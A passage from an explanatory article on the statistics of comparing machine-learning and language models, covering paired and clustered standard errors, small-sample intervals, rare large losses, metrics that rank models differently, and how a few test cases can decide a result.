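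The total was very predictable. For two models of similar accuracy, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. A reader can therefore roughly estimate the standard error of the difference from just the accuracy and the number of questions. For two models that each solve about 70% of 500 tasks, it is roughly √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points is probably not significant.

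Wang explains the pattern with a simple model. Each question has its own probability $u$ of a correct answer, and $u$ follows a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution, where $p$ is the average accuracy. For most questions, $u$ is close to 0 or 1, so models of this quality nearly always fail or nearly always solve them. If two equally good models have the same $u$ on every question and answer independently, the variance of their paired difference is $p(1-p)$, the same as the variance of one model's score.

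Prediction noise, which comes from varying answers, was usually larger than the noise from the draw of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the draw of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified with two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth as large. The gap between those versions was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive saved copies of each version.

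Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang shows this for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. The last column of the table gives the standard error multiplied by 2.80.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Measured gap needed for p < 0.05 | True gap found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points |
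| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

Wang describes the fall from 12 points to 2–4 as a reduction in the minimum detectable difference, but these figures are the thresholds for significance. A true gap of the same size would produce a significant result only half the time. The improvement is equally large by either measure. Without it, HumanEval can separate only models that are very far apart.

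The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed, as expected from Miller's argument against lowering the temperature.

When there are only a few answers per question, averaging them leaves some prediction variance. With five answers, a fifth of it remains, and an analyst who does not subtract it will count it as data noise. In Wang's check on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

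Averaging repeated answers also changes what the comparison measures. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B has a 61% chance. With enough repeated answers, the difference becomes highly significant. But if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%. The average score is therefore misleading for someone who will take a majority vote, though it is sensible for someone who will use single answers.

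Wang's results come from tests with right-or-wrong scores. The rule for the total noise fits less well on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. Wang also treats every question as independent, which is wrong for many benchmarks.

### Test cases that come in groups

Ten questions about one passage of text are worth fewer than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong. If each group, or cluster, has $m$ cases and the losses of two cases in the same cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what the simple formula gives. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective size of the test set:

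$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0, every case counts in full, and if $\rho$ is 1, each cluster counts as a single case. For values in between, adding more cases to the same clusters soon helps very little, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by $\rho$.

An analyst who has the individual losses doesn't need to know $\rho$. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends adds up the products of the deviations for every pair of cases in the same cluster:

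$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(L_{i,c}-\bar L)(L_{j,c}-\bar L)}.$$

Here $L_{i,c}$ is the loss on case $i$ of cluster $c$. If the losses in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For a comparison of two models, the paired differences replace the losses.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The ratios determine the effective sizes in the last column.

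| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise average.

Clustering can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Miller imagines a company choosing between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads on the mathematics benchmark MATH, by 65.5% to 63.0%. Dreadnought leads on the other two benchmarks, HumanEval (86.7% to 83.6%) and MGSM (78.0% to 75.3%). (One of the paper's tables gives Dreadnought 87.7% on HumanEval, but only 86.7% fits the stated difference of 3.1 points.)

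Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points on MGSM is not significant. Accounting for both pairing and clustering, its standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 points in Galleon's favour to 6.1 in Dreadnought's. Simpler formulas give smaller standard errors because they treat the ten versions of each problem as independent. Each model has a simple standard error of 0.9 points, so the unpaired formula gives 1.3 points for the difference, which makes the lead just over two standard errors and apparently significant. Pairing without clustering, with the stated correlation of 0.37, lowers the standard error to 1.0. The HumanEval difference is not significant either, with a standard error of 2.1 points on only 164 problems. Galleon's lead on MATH, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points, is the only significant one.

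Miller writes that a careful analyst would now lean towards Galleon. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the MGSM interval still includes a 6-point lead for Dreadnought, which is larger than any lead Galleon could plausibly have on MATH. The results do show that Dreadnought's two wins are weak evidence.

Later measurements show that a badly chosen subset can make a score much less reliable. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of a mathematics problem by filling in a template with different names and numbers. When a test had 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten versions each of only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but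 it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with 10.

The correlation is often much lower than that. Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified are only weakly related, with a typical $\rho$ of about 0.04. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects still give only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

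The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters from only those few. In Qiu's tests, intervals from a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project. Taking $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions or other models worked better. For the 10 templates, the simple standard error was 3.4 points and the earlier results gave a $\rho$ of 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and multiplying 3.4 by its square root gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

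### When there are too few cases for a normal curve

Even with independent cases, the normal approximation behind the factor 1.96 is inaccurate for a small test set. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the observed losses do not vary, so the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about one time in eight.

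Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. They also simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simple intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely at every size, and bootstrap intervals did no better. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that coverage is worst when there are few cases and accuracy is high, which is common for good models on small specialist tests.

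For a single model's accuracy there is an easy remedy, the Wilson interval of 1927. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true accuracy instead of the observed one. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends it for tests of AI agents, gives the formula, with $z$ = 1.96 and $\hat p$ for the observed accuracy:

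$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or the Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior, which gives almost the same range here.

Comparing two models is harder. Suppose A and B answer the same 20 questions, and A gets every question right that B does, plus four more. The simple paired interval for A's lead is about 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and all four would favor the same model one time in eight. The exact p-value is therefore 0.125, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

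Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, and in their simulations it was the only paired method with good coverage on small test sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested it against more alternatives and prefers an interval that the statisticians Bonett and Price devised. Their method adds one imaginary case to each of the two kinds of disagreement and then applies the usual formula. In the example, the resulting interval runs from about −2 to 39 points and correctly includes zero. According to Arawjo, the Bonett-Price interval has better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method, which gets worse beyond about 125 cases.

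Bowyer and colleagues mostly average coverage over true accuracies drawn from the same prior that their method assumes, which favours it, although they also report tests with other priors. Arawjo gives more weight to worst-case coverage, which is the safer guide for someone who will run one comparison and does not know the true accuracies. The Bonett–Price interval is also simpler to compute. For small test sets with clusters, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage.

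Both studies advise against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 cases. Neither gives a number above which the simple interval is safe for every purpose. Bowyer and colleagues reject the idea of such a cut-off, but they accept the simple interval for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions.

### Large losses that the test set misses

With log loss, even thousands of cases may be too few. If a model makes a certain error once in 10,000 cases, a test set of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no example of it. This hardly matters for the Brier score, because such an error adds at most 0.0001 to the expected loss, but under log loss one such error can outweigh all the other cases combined.

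Suppose models A and B forecast temperature. On ordinary days, A's log loss is lower by 0.01 on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. But A's forecasts are narrow normal curves, and once in 10,000 days the temperature falls 20 of the curve's standard deviations from its centre. That adds 20²/2 = 200 to A's log loss for that day. Averaged over all days, this adds 200/10,000 = 0.02 to A's loss, which outweighs its usual advantage of 0.01, so B has the lower expected loss by 0.01.

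Nine in ten test sets contain no such day. In a typical one, A is ahead by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.1/√1,000 = 0.003 and a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.016. The average has the wrong sign, and the standard error is about a twentieth of its true value of 0.063, because the missing days account for nearly all of the variance. The bootstrap gives the same wrong answer because it can only resample days in the test set.

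If the test set does contain one of these days, A appears worse by 0.19, the standard error rises to 0.20, and the interval includes zero. In this example, 1,000 cases lead either to a confident wrong answer or to no answer. Detecting the true difference with 80% power would take about 315,000 cases.

If a model has no failures in $n$ independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so 1,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. This does not limit how large the loss from each failure could be, but researchers can cap that loss by changing the forecasts before the test. For yes-or-no outcomes, a model that never gives either outcome a probability below 0.1% has a log loss of at most 6.9 on any case, so an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases adds no more than 0.0007 to its expected loss.

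## When two metrics give opposite verdicts, both with narrow intervals

A large enough test set can establish which of two models has the lower expected loss, but the answer may depend on which loss is used. Deshpande and colleagues built two simple models for which 395,000 test cases are enough to establish that one model is better under one loss and the other is better under a different loss.

In their simulation, each case has an input $x$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 25, and an outcome $y$ that scatters around the line $y=x$. The scatter follows a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Its density is $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|y-c|/b}$, where $c$ is the centre and $b=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ is the scale.

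The normal model predicts a normal curve centred on $\theta x$, so it can match the true line but not the shape of the noise. The shifted Laplace model has the right shape of noise, but it is centred on $0.45+\theta x$, so its line cannot pass through the origin as the true line does. Deshpande and colleagues fitted the slope and spread of both models to 100,000 training cases by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that give the training data the highest probability density.

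| | Normal model | Shifted Laplace model |
|---|---|---|
| Test log-likelihood (higher is better) | −1.420 | −1.389 |
| Standard error | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| RMSE (lower is better) | 1.000 | 1.025 |
| 95% interval for RMSE | 0.997 to 1.005 | 1.022 to 1.029 |

The shifted Laplace model leads on log-likelihood by 0.031, which is about 11 standard errors of the difference even without pairing. The normal model leads on RMSE, and the two RMSE intervals do not overlap.

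### More test cases do not resolve the conflict

Since the true distribution is known, the expected value of each score can be calculated and compared with the test results. With unlimited training data, the normal model finds a slope of 1 and a variance of 1. Its expected log-likelihood is then

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm E[(y-x)^2]=-0.919-0.5=-1.419,$$

and its RMSE is 1.

The other model's slope has to make up for the wrong starting point. At input $x$, its line is off by $m(x)=0.45-(1-\theta)x$, and the expected absolute error there is $|m|+b\,e^{-|m|/b}$. For Laplace noise, maximum likelihood chooses the slope with the smallest mean absolute error. Minimising the average over all $x$ numerically gives $\theta\approx0.973$, so the line is 0.45 too high at $x=0$ and 0.22 too low at $x=25$. The mean absolute error is 0.738, which is also the best value for the model's scale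 $\lambda$. The two expected scores are

$$-\ln(2\lambda)-1=-1.3895,\qquad \mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{1+\mathrm E[m^2]}=\sqrt{1.0506}=1.025.$$

The test results agree with these values to within sampling error, so the conflict comes from the two models, and a larger test set would only measure it more precisely. A much smaller test set would also show it. The paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.55 for log-likelihood and 0.45 for squared error. Detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 630 cases for squared error and about 2,700 for log-likelihood, though under 1% of the cases produce the log-likelihood gap, as the next section shows.

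The Laplace model also has the worse mean absolute error, at 0.738 against 0.707 for the normal model. RMSE and log-likelihood disagree because RMSE depends only on the line, while log-likelihood depends on the whole predicted distribution. Having the right noise distribution raises the Laplace model's log-likelihood so much that it would stay ahead on that metric until its starting point was off by about 0.6.

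### A conflict that an analyst could repair

In a second example from Deshpande and colleagues, the outcomes follow a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1. Both models are Gaussian processes, which fit a flexible curve with a predicted spread around it. The first has a repeating pattern built in and follows the wave well, with an RMSE of 0.355 (95% interval 0.351 to 0.360), but Deshpande and colleagues fixed its noise variance at 1.6, 16 times the true value. The second fits a nearly flat line, with an RMSE of 0.737 (0.729 to 0.745). On 10,000 test cases, the second model still has a substantially higher log-likelihood.

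For a normal forecast with variance $v$ and mean squared error $M$, the expected log loss is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{M}{2v},$$

which is lowest when $v=M$. If each model's predicted variance is treated as constant, the formula gives a log loss of about 1.19 for the periodic model and 1.11 for the flat one. Resetting the periodic model's variance to match its errors would lower its log loss to about 0.38, and it would then win on both metrics.

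A better log-likelihood therefore does not show what has improved. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, point to a well-known paper on Monte Carlo dropout, a method for estimating a neural network's uncertainty. In that paper, the method had equal or better log-likelihood than competing methods on all ten datasets, but it also had a lower RMSE on nine of them. The gain in log-likelihood may have come from better predictions, better uncertainty estimates, or both.

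### Each loss measures a different distance from the truth

Part of any expected loss is unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knew the true distribution could not predict the noise. Subtracting that part leaves the loss due to the model's own errors. For log loss, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(p(y)/\pi(y))$, where $p$ is the true density and $\pi$ the predicted one. For squared error, it is the average squared difference between the predicted mean and the true mean.

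| Shortfall compared with the true distribution | Normal model | Shifted Laplace model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.051 |

Log loss, the Brier score and squared error are all proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the true probabilities. If one of the candidates is the true distribution, no proper scoring rule can rank another candidate above it, although some allow a tie, as squared error does between the normal model and the truth. Properness does not guarantee how two wrong forecasts will be ranked.

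Two metrics can rank forecasters differently even on a single event. Suppose the true chance of rain is 10%, and two forecasters say 0.1% and 25%. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by the squared gap between the stated and true probabilities. The excess is therefore 0.010 for the 0.1% forecast and 0.023 for the 25% forecast. On log loss, the excesses are 0.37 and 0.07, so the order reverses. A forecast of 10% would have a better expected score than either of them on both metrics.

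The same can happen among losses designed for the same kind of point prediction. A loss is consistent for the mean if reporting the true mean gives the lowest expected loss. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that these losses all have the form

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x),$$

where $x$ is the forecast and $\phi$ is a convex function. Setting $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. Setting $\phi(t)=-\ln t$ gives QLIKE, $y/x-\ln(y/x)-1$, which is used for positive quantities such as the volatility of share prices. If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.5 beats a forecast of 1.7 on squared error (0.25 against 0.49) but loses on QLIKE (0.31 against 0.12).

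*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives conditions under which all consistent losses rank two forecasters the same way. The forecasters must use correctly specified models, the models must have no estimation error, and one forecaster's information must include all of the other's. Real comparisons seldom meet the first two conditions, because models are simplifications fitted to limited data. The choice of loss matters less in some special cases. For one kind of average of proportions that sum to one, *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) proves that all consistent losses give the same ranking when there are at least three categories.

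The condition on information matters even if neither forecaster makes a mistake. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On one day in five, Ann knows for certain whether it will rain, and on the other days she says 50%. Ben says 75% on half of the days and 25% on the other half, and it rains on exactly 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. Both make the best possible use of what they know. Ben has the better Brier score (0.188 against 0.200), but Ann has the better log loss (0.555 against 0.562).

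### When one forecast wins under every suitable loss

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain such reversals by breaking each loss down into simple decisions. Suppose a farmer can pay $\theta$ to protect a crop, and rain on an unprotected crop costs 1. The farmer should pay when the chance of rain is above $\theta$. Paying on a dry day wastes $\theta$, and not paying on a wet day costs $1-\theta$ more than paying would have. The forecast's elementary score at threshold $\theta$ is the average of these avoidable costs when the farmer follows the forecast.

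Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of elementary scores over the thresholds from 0 to 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss uses the weight $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Ben's forecasts are better for farmers whose thresholds are between 31% and 69%, and Ann's are better for farmers with more extreme thresholds, which log loss weights more heavily.

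If a forecast's elementary score is at least as good as its rival's at every threshold, the forecast is at least as good under every proper scoring rule for such events. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance, and they recommend checking for it by plotting both forecasts' elementary scores against $\theta$, which they call a Murphy diagram. If the curves cross, as Ann's and Ben's do, some users should prefer one forecast and some the other.

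Forecasts of a mean have a similar breakdown, in which $\theta$ is the price of an investment and $y$ its uncertain return. In a wind-speed example, Ehm and colleagues plot the difference between two forecasting methods at each threshold, with 95% confidence bands that hold for one threshold at a time. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) gives a formal test of whether one forecast beats another under all consistent losses, and *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) studies when such dominance should hold in theory.

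In the straight-line example, the normal model predicts the true mean at every $x$, so no other model can beat its point predictions under any loss that is consistent for the mean. It still loses on log-likelihood, which depends on the whole predicted distribution, because a model can predict the mean correctly and get the rest of the distribution wrong.

### A classifier that is right more often but has worse log loss

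In classification, the conflict is often between accuracy and confidence. Suppose classifiers A and B answer yes-or-no questions. A always gives its answer a probability of 0.999999 and is right 99% of the time. B always gives its answer 0.95 and is right 98% of the time.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% | A |
| Brier score | 0.010 | 0.021 | A |
| Log loss | 0.138 | 0.110 | B |

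Nearly all of A's log loss comes from its errors, each of which has a loss of $-\ln(0.000001)=13.8$. One error in a hundred answers adds 0.138 to the mean log loss. B's errors have a loss of only 3.0 each, but B also has a loss of 0.05 on every correct answer because it is less confident than it should be.

The number of cases needed to establish each result depends on how often the two classifiers fail on the same questions. If their errors are independent, the standard deviations of the paired differences are 0.17 for the 0–1 error, 0.16 for the Brier score and 1.44 for log loss. The next table gives the expected gap divided by its standard error.

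| Test cases | Accuracy (A leads) | Brier score (A leads) | Log loss (B leads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

A's lead reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 900 cases on the Brier score and 1,100 on accuracy, while B's lead on log loss takes about 10,100. Reaching 80% power takes roughly 1,800, 2,300 and 20,600 cases, respectively. If B also got wrong every question that A got wrong, B's lead would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 6,200 cases.

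As with the periodic model, the conflict disappears if the analyst corrects the stated probabilities. If A's stated probability were 0.99 and B's were 0.98, their log losses would be 0.056 and 0.098, and A would do better on all three metrics. But someone who has to use the classifiers uncorrected and relies on their stated probabilities has good reason to care about the log loss.

### Which disagreements are real conflicts

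The three rows of the last table support different conclusions. At 40,000 cases, both results are decisive but favor different models. The analyst can report with confidence that A is better on accuracy and B is better on log loss, but a single ranking can't convey both results.

At 2,000 cases, A would typically have a significant lead on accuracy and B a nonsignificant lead on log loss. The second result leaves open whether the models differ in log loss, so it supports neither reporting a conflict nor concluding that they differ only in accuracy. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned in 2006 against drawing such conclusions from a difference in significance. In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them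 is 15 with a standard error of 14, so the studies give little evidence that the two effects differ.

Accuracy and log loss have different units, so subtracting one gap from the other, or comparing their intervals directly, would mean little. With 2,000 cases, the 95% interval for B's lead on log loss would run from about −0.035 to 0.091. That range includes both the true lead for B and a lead for A, so a test of that size would not show whether the metrics disagree.

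With 400 cases, neither result would usually be significant, and opposite signs mean very little. If two models were equally good on both metrics and the errors in the two measured gaps were independent, the gaps would have opposite signs half the time.

A comparison of language models by Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, gives two decisive and opposite results. They asked models short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and had them state their confidence in each answer. Their score assumes a user who relies on an answer only if the stated confidence is at least $t$. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and ignoring an answer is worth 0. Averaged over all values of $t$, an answer given with confidence $s$ scores

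$$s\ \text{ if right},\qquad s+\ln(1-s)\ \text{ if wrong}.$$

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence is the true probability of being right. The expected score is 0.86 for classifier A and 0.89 for classifier B. A is the better choice for any user who requires less than 99% confidence. But for a user who requires 99.9%, A's answers average −9 because each error subtracts 999, whereas that user would ignore all of B's answers and score 0.

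On SimpleQA, Meta's Llama 3.3 answered 19.4% of questions correctly (±2.4) and OpenAI's GPT-oss answered 12.0% (±2.0). GPT-oss was far ahead on the confidence score, at −0.66 (±0.05) against −2.97 (±0.24). The sizes of the margins are consistent with 95% intervals. Even without pairing the models' results by question, the intervals are about 4 to 11 points for Llama's lead in accuracy and about 2.1 to 2.6 for GPT-oss's lead in the confidence score.

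The second result is fragile despite its narrow intervals. When Wu and colleagues asked each model for three candidate answers with probabilities and used the most probable one, the scores were −0.25 (±0.06) for Llama and −0.22 (±0.02) for GPT-oss, which is not a significant difference. When they corrected the stated confidence using a separate set of questions, Llama moved ahead, with 0.024 (±0.007) against 0.000 (±0.006) for GPT-oss. The original gap measured how the two models stated their confidence when asked in one way.

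### Rankings of AI models that depend on the measure

Current rankings of AI models can also give opposite verdicts, often without intervals. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks. Someone choosing a model to write software should give more weight to the software engineering result, but both gaps are small and can't support a firm choice without intervals.

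Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them against the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. This disagrees less with the index than the two regression models disagree with each other, because a tie on one measure does not contradict a lead on another. If the paired differences between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap on 11 tasks would have to reach about 13 points to be significant (the multiplier for so few cases is 2.23 instead of 1.96). A tie on so few tasks is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

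The index and the graded work differ in both tasks and scoring. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. An index also compares models only with one another, so its leaders can still fall short of a fixed standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI again tested six models on its own work in November, none met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

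Another benchmark shows a similar split between the overall result and one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but calls it bad at software engineering.

### Should researchers report only the metric that matters?

One could argue that conflicting metrics are harmless because researchers should choose the metric that matches their purpose and ignore the rest. Deshpande and colleagues lean toward this view when they advise researchers to commit to a stated goal and use a metric suited to it. If a power company pays a penalty proportional to the squared error of its demand forecast, the normal model is the right choice, whatever its log-likelihood.

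This works when there is one user with known costs. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) distinguishes that situation from one in which the costs are unclear and the score is used only for ranking. Published benchmarks are usually in the second situation, because their readers have different costs. A benchmark that reported only the Brier score would hide that some users should prefer Ann's forecasts. Evaluators also have to choose the metric before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick the one that favours their own model. The paper recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will be used to compare them.

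A more basic problem is that the chosen metric may be only a proxy for what matters. Cheng and Toda (2026), in *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, compared models of how men's earnings change over time, using 28,422 observations of 4,683 men in the United States. Economists often choose the parameters of such models to match selected statistics, such as the spread of yearly changes in earnings. The paper fixed 70 of these targets in advance. Fitting the models to the targets reduced the mismatch with them by about 80% compared with fitting by likelihood. But all four models fitted to the targets described the men's complete earnings histories worse than even the simplest comparable model fitted by likelihood.

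Economists use these earnings models to predict saving, but matching the targets turned out to reveal little about it. For one model, versions that matched the targets almost equally well implied average assets anywhere from 3.1 to 9.3. A second metric helped to show that the first, though chosen openly and in advance, left the question of saving largely unanswered.

Reporting only one metric is therefore reasonable when it measures the user's actual losses and was chosen before the test. Otherwise, a second metric can show that the ranking depends on the choice of metric or, as with the overconfident classifier, that a model has an easily corrected fault.

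### Is log loss a neutral default?

If the purpose is unclear, log loss may seem the natural choice. It takes the whole predicted distribution into account, and only the true distribution minimizes it. It is also essentially the only strictly proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Deshpande and colleagues mention that some statisticians call it "non-informative" for this reason. Cheng and Toda recommend likelihood for choosing between models and targeted statistics for finding where the chosen model fails, but they stress that all of their models are wrong to some degree.

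These are good reasons to report log loss, but they do not make it neutral. Its weights on the thresholds favour users who face extreme odds, and other weights would also give a proper score. A log loss close to the best possible also does not guarantee good predictions of any particular quantity, such as the mean. Suppose a forecast gives 99.9% weight to the true distribution and puts the remaining 0.1% of the probability around a value 10,000 units above the true mean. The density at every outcome is at least 99.9% of the true density, so the log loss rises by at most about 0.001. But the predicted mean is 10 units too high, and moving that 0.1% further away can make the error arbitrarily large.

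Log loss is an even poorer guide when the goal is not prediction. In another simulation, Deshpande and colleagues used a straight-line model that wrongly assumed constant noise, and asked whether the outcome depends on the input. The exact Bayesian calculation gave a 95% credible interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, which excludes zero. They then compared several approximations on 10,000 test cases. The one with the highest test log-likelihood gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, because its extra uncertainty about the slope happened to compensate for noise the model left out. A researcher who chose the approximation by log-likelihood would have concluded that the data could not show whether the slope differed from zero.

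## When a few test cases decide the result

On 395,000 test cases, the shifted Laplace model beats the normal model on log-likelihood by more than 30 paired standard errors. Yet removing the 0.8% of cases that most favour the shifted Laplace model would eliminate its lead. The standard error doesn't measure this sensitivity, because it reflects only random draws of cases, and a random draw almost never leaves out all of those cases.

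Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how small a share of cases an analyst could drop to reverse a conclusion, if the analyst could choose which ones. They developed the method for economics. One of their examples is a study in Oregon, where officials held a lottery to offer public health insurance to people on a waiting list. On one measure, whether people said their health was better than poor, the estimated effect of insurance was 0.099 with a standard error of 0.018, or 5.5 standard errors above zero. Dropping 155 of about 23,500 people (0.66%) changed the sign of the estimate. Dropping 219 (0.94%) produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

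### Influence scores

Trying every possible subset is hopeless. There are about a billion ways to drop four cases out of 400, and at one second per analysis they would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore give each case a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the case stays in and 0 if it is dropped, and calculate how fast the result changes as that weight moves away from 1. This rate of change is the case's influence score:

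$$\psi_i=\frac{\partial\,\text{result}}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{\text{all weights}=1}.$$

Adding up the influence scores of several cases gives the approximate effect of dropping them together. The analyst drops the cases with the most influence in the chosen direction and reruns the analysis once. If this reverses the conclusion, the conclusion is certainly fragile. If it doesn't, the approximation may have missed a small set of cases that would.

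When the result is a mean paired difference, the weighted result is $\sum w_i d_i/\sum w_i$, and its derivative is

$$\psi_i=\frac{d_i-\bar d}{n}.$$

The most influential cases are then those with the largest differences in the leader's favour. The analyst sorts the cases by that difference, largest first, and drops them from the top until the average of the rest reaches zero. This finds the exact smallest set of cases whose removal eliminates the lead.

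Right-or-wrong scores make it easier still. In the earlier comparison of two classifiers on 1,000 cases, A alone was right on 60 and B alone on 30, so A led by 30. Dropping one of those 60 cases cuts A's lead by one, so dropping 31 of them (3.1% of the test set) puts B ahead. The share of cases that must be dropped to reverse the ranking is always about the same as the gap in accuracy. Dropping only 13 of the 60 makes A's lead nonsignificant.

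### Why more cases do not help

Broderick and colleagues reduce the question to two numbers. The first is the signal-to-noise ratio, which for a paired comparison is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The second, $T_a$, depends on the shape of the tail when the analyst drops a share $a$ of the cases. The result is non-robust at that share when

$$\frac{\bar d}{s_d}\le T_a,\qquad T_a=\frac1n\sum_{i\,\text{dropped}}\frac{d_i-\bar d}{s_d}.$$

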